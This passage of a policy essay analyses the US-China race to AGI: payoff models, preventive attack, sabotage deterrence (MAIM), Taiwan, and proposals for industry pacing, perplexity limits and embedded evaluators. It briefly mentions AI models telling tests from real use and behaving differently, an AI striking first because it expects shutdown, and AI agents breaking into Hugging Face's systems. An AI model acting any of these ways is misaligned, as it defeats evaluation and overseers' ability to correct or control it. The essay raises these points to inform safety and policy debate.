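That is true only in the strict sense. On their revised numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. Then the United States gets 1 by racing, and by holding back it gets, on average, 3 multiplied by the probability that China also holds back. Holding back is better if that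 probability is above one in three.

Supporters of racing can reply that China may not respond this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that there was not yet a race to AGI, citing evidence such as the open publication of many frontier models. Chinese companies have since moved closer to racing, which makes American restraint less likely to change what they do. But Beijing still seems to care mainly about adopting AI, so an American sprint could push it toward a race it might otherwise avoid.

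*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) raises a different objection, which is stronger against people who expect winning to bring dominance. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, but argues that both assumptions make racing more dangerous. A rival that expected to be at America's mercy might attack before America finished the project. AI would have to improve extremely quickly for a lead to become decisive before others caught up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If it escaped control, people would face a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies.

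In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, like the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each country holds back if it expects the other to. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

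The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a value of only 2 out of 10. If they gave it 9, the necessary chance would rise to one in two. They justify the low value by citing the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power, so the disagreement is largely about how well a lone winner would fare.

One reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that a government that only partly believes the paper's assumptions could still race, as insurance against a small chance that superintelligence brings dominance. But if dominance is unlikely, the benefit of racing for it shrinks along with the danger. The remaining benefit is the ordinary economic and military value of being ahead, which is closer to Anthropic's case. Katzke and Futerman themselves say the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

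Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States has no reason to race if China hasn't recognized the importance of superintelligence. Another reply is that an American official might expect China to recognize it in two years and want to be far ahead by then. Aschenbrenner thought in these terms when he wrote about what would happen once China's leaders recognized the importance of AGI. But a visible American sprint could lead them to recognize it sooner.

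Supporters also argue that a lead lets a country take more care over safety, and models of the race partly support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a bigger advantage can take more precautions. But a country has to give up some of its lead to get this benefit, and Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up roughly all of America's present lead over China. Racing can also reduce the time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI models before the next replaces it.

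Slowing the rival down is a better way to gain this room. Most of what Anthropic wants from the US government, such as tighter chip controls and action against distillation, would lengthen the American lead without requiring American companies to go faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as part of racing, but it doesn't carry all the same risks as going faster. The extra months could make AI development safer if the leader uses them for safety work, but not if it uses them to build more capable systems.

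### Who would hold the advantage?

If the United States or China had AGI, in practice a few people would decide what it did. Depending on who built it, they might be company executives, government officials or the leaders of a secret project. *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, warns that by the end of the decade the US military could be only the fourth most powerful entity in America, behind three AI developers. That seems exaggerated for now, because a government can control the electricity, chips and laws that companies depend on, but it would be much less so if the companies' systems could defeat a modern army.

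Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage over foreign armies would also be an advantage over one's own country. Coups and dictatorships normally depend on many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or carry out orders. Aschenbrenner warned that a dictator with an obedient robot army and police force would no longer need their cooperation, and Anthropic makes a similar point about automated repression. The same reasoning applies to an elected leader or a chief executive. Their countries' constitutions would still forbid a coup, but fewer people could stop one.

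Katzke and Futerman suggest that AI systems should have principles that override their operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This could help, but someone would have to choose the principles and check that the systems followed them. A race would make that harder because it encourages speed and secrecy. Aschenbrenner put his hope in the checks and balances of the American Constitution. These have proved durable, but they were designed for a government that acts through people.

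While several American companies have similar systems, none can easily dominate the others or the government. But to gain the largest possible lead over China, the United States might merge their efforts into one national project, which would remove this protection. Tight security would add to the risk, since fewer people would know what the project was doing. The most effective policy for keeping AGI from an authoritarian government could therefore put a very small group in control of it at home.

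### Weighing the gain against the risk

The choice between racing and holding back depends partly on how bad a rival's victory would be. Let a safe win for one's own side be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a rival's safe win *r*. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe and *p* is the chance of being first when there is no catastrophe, the expected value is

(1 − *c*) × (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

Suppose racing raises the chance of being first from 60% to 80%, but also raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 12%. Holding back is then worth 0.57 + 0.38*r*, and racing is worth 0.704 + 0.176*r*. Racing is better only if *r* is below about 0.66. All these numbers are illustrative, and the answer changes quickly with the added danger:

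| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Racing is better if a rival's win is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 12% | 0.66 |
| 18% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.13 |
| 29% or more | 0 (the rival's win would have to be worse than catastrophe) |

At 25%, racing would make sense only for someone who thinks a rival's win would be almost as bad as a catastrophe. If catastrophe means human extinction, that is an extreme view. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the first atomic test that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

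Doubts about what the winner would gain also weaken the case for racing. In the 12% example, suppose there is only a 50% chance that being first brings a lasting advantage, and that otherwise nobody dominates, an outcome worth 0.9. The threshold for *r* then falls from 0.66 to about 0.35. If instead one's own win is worth only 0.7, because concentrated power might end democracy at home, the threshold falls from 0.66 to 0.46.

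These numbers leave out the cost of delay. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated that giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if doing so brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP. Going somewhat more slowly would presumably cost much less.

The best argument for racing is that the rival will race anyway, as Tan's model assumes. Suppose that holding back gives a 30% chance of being first and a 15% chance of catastrophe, while racing raises these to 60% and 20%. Racing is then better for any *r* below about 0.82, so even someone who thought a rival's win fairly tolerable would race.

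Katzke and Futerman give an example of the same reasoning, in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. It would choose not to if an agreement it trusted lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

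## Could the race lead to sabotage or war?

A war between the United States and China over AGI is unlikely, mainly because both countries have nuclear weapons. Sabotage is more likely, because a state can carry it out secretly and deny it. War and sabotage both become more tempting if a government believes that AGI will arrive suddenly and give its owner power over everyone else. Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to deter countries from rushing to superintelligence, but the threat would be hard to carry out and could start the conflict it is meant to prevent.

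### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when a state does something to protect itself and its rivals can't tell whether it is preparing to attack them. The rivals arm in response, the first state takes this as proof of hostility, and everyone ends up less safe even if none of them wanted war.

Defensive measures in an AGI race can easily look threatening to a rival, because many of them could also be steps toward dominance. Suppose Washington fears that Chinese spies will steal a model, so it moves the leading companies' research into guarded sites and stops them from publishing. This would look to Beijing much like the start of a secret superintelligence project. If the new security worked, Chinese intelligence would also lose sight of the research, and Beijing would have to plan for the worst.

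AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

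In a preventive attack, a state uses force now because it expects to be weaker later. A rising power can promise to behave well once it is stronger, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Its rival may therefore prefer a damaging fight today to a future in which it can't fight at all.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework for when AGI might push a state to launch a preventive attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four main variables from a later version of the paper in *Import AI 430* (2025): the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

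A simple calculation shows how these variables combine. Let *q* be the chance that AGI would give the rival dominance, *h* the chance that the rival would abuse it, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let *L* be the harm of living under a hostile rival's dominance, *W* the harm of nuclear war and *k* the chance that the attack leads to one. Ignoring other costs, attacking is worthwhile if

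*s* × *q* × *h* × *L* > *k* × *W*.

Suppose two governments face the same rival with the same data centers and differ only in their estimates of *q* and *h*. For both, nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination, and the attack has a 50% chance of working. A government that puts *q* at 50% and *h* at 40% should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 5%. One that puts both at 90% would accept a risk of about 20%.

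The later version of RAND's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may have better weapons because of it, while a state trying to stop a rival from getting AGI first would be risking war based on a forecast. On present evidence, the United States is most likely to have AGI first, so China would have as much reason to worry about being attacked as the United States would.

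The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. This is some evidence that a race to AGI need not lead to war.

The risk of war also depends on how quickly AI changes the balance of power. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to risk war. The CNAS (2026) argument that AGI would not automatically bring dominance is therefore also a reason to expect peace, if governments believe it.

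*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Clark infers from this that if people who work on AI policy persuade leaders that AI will be extremely powerful, they may also make those leaders more willing to attack.

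Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control. This protection against war may already be weakening, now that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has warned of an intelligence explosion.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter states from aggressive bids for AI dominance. Under what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any such bid before it succeeded. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer.

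They reason that a state can't safely let a rival finish such a project, because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They think that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, and that the major powers are therefore already in this situation, whether or not they recognize it.

The threat is against a rival's AI project and would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on the project, and could then secretly interfere with training so that models came out late or didn't work. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to physical strikes. The hope is that if both sides understand these steps in advance, neither will mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war.

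Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Neither superpower could gain by attacking, because the other could destroy it even after a surprise attack. Similarly, a bid for superintelligence under MAIM could gain a country nothing, because its rival could disable the project.

However, a country that started a nuclear war would lose its cities, while a country whose bid for superintelligence was stopped would lose only a project and could try again. If success were worth ten times what the project cost, the bid would be worth making unless the rival had at least a 90% chance of stopping it.

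To stop another country's AGI project, a rival would have to see it, recognize that it had crossed a line, be able to disable it, and be willing to do so. If each of these was 80% likely and they were independent, the chance of all four would be only 41%. For the combined chance to reach 90%, each would have to be more than 97% likely. A rival could make up for a lower chance of success by threatening something more valuable than the project, but that would bring both countries closer to war.

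### Could each side see what the other is doing?

China could probably monitor American AI projects. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by an AI policy think tank, predicts that China will watch these projects closely and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent it. If CSET was right that the United States could not monitor Chinese research in enough detail, it may know less about China's projects. MAIM requires each side to monitor the other closely. Good security at AI companies would make that harder, but the United States needs it for other reasons.

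IAPS also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they keep doubting it, China could know a great deal about an American project's progress and still see no reason to stop it.

The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is more dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Suppose a country makes a bid for superintelligence in one month out of 20, and its rival's analysts raise the alarm in 90% of the months with a bid and 10% of the months without one. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Mazarr and two colleagues earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so intensely that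 misunderstandings become likely.

### Where would the red line be?

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line because nobody could miss a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list this first among the things that make MAD work, and argue that MAIM doesn't work in the same way. Mazarr agrees that AI has no clear threshold at which to attack.

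Recursive self-improvement seems the natural threshold for an attack, but it is already hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. If the threshold is AI that doubles the speed of research, METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that an American company may have reached it or be close. There is no public sign that Beijing treated this as a reason to attack.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the plan with a 2023 proposal from the same institute. In that proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center from the air. According to Abecassis, such a threat assumes that at some level of progress, outsiders can both notice a project and stop it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

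There may be no level of AI capability at which a red line would work. A line set late, when the danger is plain, may leave a rival only weeks to act, while one set early will cover ordinary commercial work, so each side will cross it constantly. Supporters of deterrence can reply that a vague line also works, because a cautious government will stay well back from it. But a government that thinks it is losing may not be cautious, and a company trying to release its next model before a competitor may not know that the line exists.

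### Could a state disable a rival's project?

Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But the argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't require an attacker to hit them all. A leading project may depend on a few very large data centers, and interfering with one training run could delay it.

Sabotage could probably only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after an attack they can go back to the last good copy. They would also still have their methods and researchers. An attacker would therefore have to keep attacking. If each attack delayed the project by three months and carried a 2% risk of a wider war, a five-year delay would take 20 attacks and carry a 33% risk of such a war.

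Mazarr argues that a country could block a rival's attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came, which gives it a reason to go faster. If so, MAIM could speed up the race.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

Rendall and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power to stop something as harmless-looking as research. They don't rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

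Threats of secret sabotage are easier to believe, but the secrecy makes them a weaker deterrent. Sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for an ordinary fault, and a country that thinks it has a software bug will fix the bug and carry on. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to let the victim know what happened, which invites retaliation and reveals how the saboteur got in.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics mainly by arguing that states will threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. With the right stabilizing measures, they argue, governments could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good reply to critics who object only that MAIM would be dangerous, since unplanned sabotage could be worse. Their prediction also has some theoretical support, as mutual sabotage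 is the dominant equilibrium in Root's model of the United States and China.

But the reply doesn't show that deterrence would succeed, and it relies on a prediction about how governments will think. Mazarr finds that neither government thinks this way yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese officials suggest that they expect a gradual competition. Announcing a policy of sabotage could persuade them otherwise. The critics make the stronger case on whether MAIM would keep the peace, though Hendrycks and colleagues may still be right about what frightened governments would do.

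### Vulnerable or protected?

Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first. MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. He instead proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium," in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also keep investing in AI, improve its intelligence gathering, and spread out and protect its data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making the AI industry harder to damage. They say their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

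This is the opposite of what MAIM requires, since a country can't deter a project it can't damage. Nuclear history has precedents for both positions. Hardened missile silos made the Cold War safer, because a country that knew its missiles would survive an attack didn't have to launch them in a hurry. Missile defenses seemed dangerous, because a country with good ones might risk striking first, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed by treaty to limit them.

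Whether protecting a data center makes conflict less likely depends mainly on how fast AI improves. If superintelligence could arrive suddenly and give its owner dominance, protecting the project would mean protecting an attempt at conquest. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, a well-protected data center mostly gives its owner one less reason to panic. But his plan offers little if he is wrong, because a promise not to attack would be least believable when it mattered most. Mazarr himself says that promises alone wouldn't be enough.

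### Where the nuclear comparison fails

American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test within weeks of the explosion in August 1949. The arrival of AGI would produce no comparable evidence. A company can finish a model and use it only internally for months, and even people who have studied the model may disagree about whether it is AGI.

Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A uranium enrichment plant destroyed by an air strike may take years to rebuild. If an air strike destroys a data center, the owner loses expensive chips but may still have a copy of the model elsewhere. Thieves can copy the model too, so a country could sabotage its main rival and then find a third country running the same model.

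The largest difference from the nuclear arms race is probably that private companies are building AGI. Governments ran the nuclear programs, so a leader who wanted to hold back could give the order. Today a government could face an attack over a project it hadn't ordered and didn't fully understand. The same data center may train a new model and run services for banks and hospitals, so an attack to stop the training could harm many civilians.

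AI agents could also break into computer systems on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese developer's systems, Beijing would have to work out whether the US government, a company, or nobody in particular was responsible. Under MAIM, it would also have to decide whether the break-in was the first step of a larger attack.

### Taiwan

Taiwan, which China claims as its own, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

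The United States depends more on Taiwan's factories for AI chips than China does. American AI companies get most of their chips from there, while export controls keep the best ones from China. If a war or blockade stopped production, both countries would keep the chips they had, but Nvidia would lose most of its output, while Huawei, which makes its chips in China, would lose much less. A Chinese government that thought AGI would be decisive and expected to lose the race could see a war or blockade as a way to slow the United States without striking American soil.

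Beijing has strong reasons not to do this. A war over Taiwan could become a war with the United States and would do enormous damage to China's own economy, which also uses Taiwanese chips. The American chips that Chinese AI companies rent abroad were presumably mostly made in Taiwan too. Beijing also doesn't seem to expect AGI soon, so for now AI is probably a minor part of its thinking about the island.

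American policy could change that. If the November 2026 rule on rented chips works, Chinese AI companies will have less to lose from a halt in Taiwan's production. New chip factories in the United States would make American companies less vulnerable to a halt, but until the factories opened, they would give Beijing a reason to act sooner if it was going to act at all.

### Three risks of racing

The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues describes war as one of three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose the race, since at most one country can win it. The race might also cause a war, or end with people losing control of AI altogether. Rendall and colleagues call the first two dangers familiar from earlier arms races and the third new.

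War could come without anyone planning a preventive attack. As armies automate, leaders have less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state that feared losing its nuclear weapons might let a computer decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Several governments have promised not to do so, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. Even an unfounded fear that AI could find a country's hidden submarines might make its leaders quicker to fire. The Perry World House volume contains differing views on whether the uncertain years before AGI or the race itself would be more dangerous.

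The risks also worsen one another. A government that fears attack will be more secretive, cooperate less on safety and give researchers less time for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues also describe a security dilemma between people and machines. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect people to shut it down, so each could have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

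They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, since they see little sign that China has joined one. That is now truer of the Chinese government than of some Chinese companies. The risk of losing is the weakest of their three arguments against racing, because a country that doesn't race can also fall behind. It is a reason for the United States not to race only if doing so would make China speed up too.

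Rendall and colleagues also propose that countries share solutions to the alignment problem, whatever China intends. They cite a Cold War precedent. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Sharing may be harder with AI because a system that reliably does what its owner intends is also a better weapon, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

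## Could companies slow down together?

AI companies could probably slow down together if a law required it. A private agreement would be much less likely to hold, because rivals would struggle to check compliance, nobody could punish a company for breaking it, and a court might treat it as a cartel. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want limits that would bind the whole industry. By early December 2026, however, the companies had not even agreed on what to limit, and several bills in Congress would let the government decide.

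To hold back together for three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to define "holding back" by something they can measure, such as the compute in a training run. Each company would need to know what the other two are doing in-house, where most of the work happens. They would also need legal permission to make the agreement. And a company that broke it would have to lose more than it gained by getting ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the only penalty is that everyone goes back to racing, which would do little to deter a company that has already built a lead in secret.

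### The proposals so far

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and Amodei linked to it when he used the phrase in his September essay. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders time to confirm that they have, without halting training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were so weak that studying them, which he compares to doing human psychology on bacteria, would have taught people little about controlling AI agents.

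His plan had three steps. Companies would give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and the second requires its rivals to agree.

On November 30 Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes them:

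- Companies assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
- A company waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies meet set safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

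A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how far superintelligence can exceed people, and the limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman say a common standard is needed because OpenAI now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

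The two plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman describe standards that companies would share, with no particular role for governments. *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language comparison in Diario TI, notes that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

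### What could they limit?

Training compute is the easiest quantity to check, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, after three years a fixed limit on compute would allow models that once needed eight times as much. Such gains matter more now than they used to. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks more efficient use of compute explains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

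Capability thresholds are closer to what people worry about. A rule might bar a company from going further once its model can break into well-defended networks unaided, unless the company has certain safeguards. But a company usually finds out what a model can do after training it, when it has already spent the money and created the danger. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so they may behave differently in a test.

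A third option is to limit how much of a company's research AI does, since the fear is of a research loop that runs without people. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. The limit would be hard to define, because a manager who approves 200 experiments a day without reading them is still formally in charge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has a deeper objection. He thinks the biggest jump could come from AI's contribution to pretraining algorithms alone, which could happen while people were still doing most of the research.

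Pachocki proposed a fourth quantity on November 22, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

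Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. HeadTopics' Japanese report *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains that a model that always narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores and the abilities that came with them. The third column converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

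| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki suggests that companies agree not to go below a certain score until they have passed a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He thinks AI could set off an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up. He does not name a first limit, but the obvious choice would be just short of the range in the last row.

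He concedes four weaknesses in the measure. Companies test on different text and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because nobody knows how much of any text is unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 covers 44% of the remaining distance if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only 15% if it is 0.3.

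The third weakness is the most serious. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. METR's time horizon for GPT-5, released between the two, was about 60 times GPT-4's. So a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress, most of which came from reinforcement learning and reasoning.

Comparing companies looks more manageable. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, HeadTopics reports. Still, Microsoft's AI chief says that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If a company switched to tokens that each covered 10% more text, its log-perplexity would rise by about 10%, from 0.76 to 0.84, even though the model predicted text just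 as well. Companies might make such changes on purpose, because under a limit they would want their models to look worse than they are. An independent body could prevent this by testing every company's base model on the same secret text and calculating the scores per character instead of per token.

No single measure seems good enough to base a limit on. Compute is easy to check, but companies could stay under a compute limit and still build more capable models by training more efficiently. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains in pretraining but not improvements made afterwards. A sensible limit would probably use one of these measures as an early warning, before or during training, and capability tests to decide whether the company could continue.

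### Evaluators inside the companies

Somebody has to check that the companies keep to any limits, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for this. He compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. An embedded evaluator could see a model months before the public does, read the plans for the next training run and notice if the company had quietly changed its safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

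In practice, evaluators have had less access than employees. Mowshowitz writes that both companies let evaluators in but withhold some things to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are an example. Such secrecy might be tolerable for checking a slowdown. Rivals need to know whether Anthropic is keeping to a limit, and an evaluator can confirm that without publishing how Anthropic trains its models, though rivals have to trust the evaluator.

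Karpf doubts that they should. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, and evaluators who earn as much will depend on money from the people they check. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

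These are good arguments against relying on invited evaluators, but not against the idea itself. A regulator could appoint the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the industry and make them wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected. Senator Adam Schiff was already calling for a legal requirement in September. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for truly independent monitors at every company, not only at those that volunteered.

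### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. If three companies with most of the market agreed to hold back better models for three months, their customers would get a worse product at the same price and could sue for three times their losses.

A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court said that arguments for less competition belong in Congress. Companies couldn't safely rely on encouragement from the White House either, since informal approval from officials doesn't generally protect them from the law.

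A company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and can publish its own perplexity scores. Companies can usually agree on technical safety standards too, as long as the standards aren't a way to disguise limits on output. The legal risk is greatest for an agreement on speed, which matters most for pacing. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman and Brockman word their proposal carefully, writing that companies must keep competing while they work together on standards.

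Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by imposing the limit itself. An exemption would let the companies write their own rules, and they might use the exemption to protect their profits. A legal limit wouldn't need an exemption, because companies that obey a statute are not colluding.

### The White House Accord

The federal government's main arrangement so far is voluntary. On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". The signatories promised to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and the text allows for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Gan notes that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

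*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor recreates the problem Karpf describes. A company can also pass an audit of whether it follows its safety rules while still developing AI as fast as it can.

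The government has more power over the companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. Earlier in 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then ended the standoff by lifting them. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the standoff affected politics in Washington and abroad. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may well do what officials ask, but it can't predict what they will ask or rely on them to ask the same of its rivals.

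### The bills in Congress

By December 4 there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) |
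| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main requirement | Models meet government safety standards before anyone uses them, even internally | Companies get approval before releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Deals directly with pacing | Yes | No | No |

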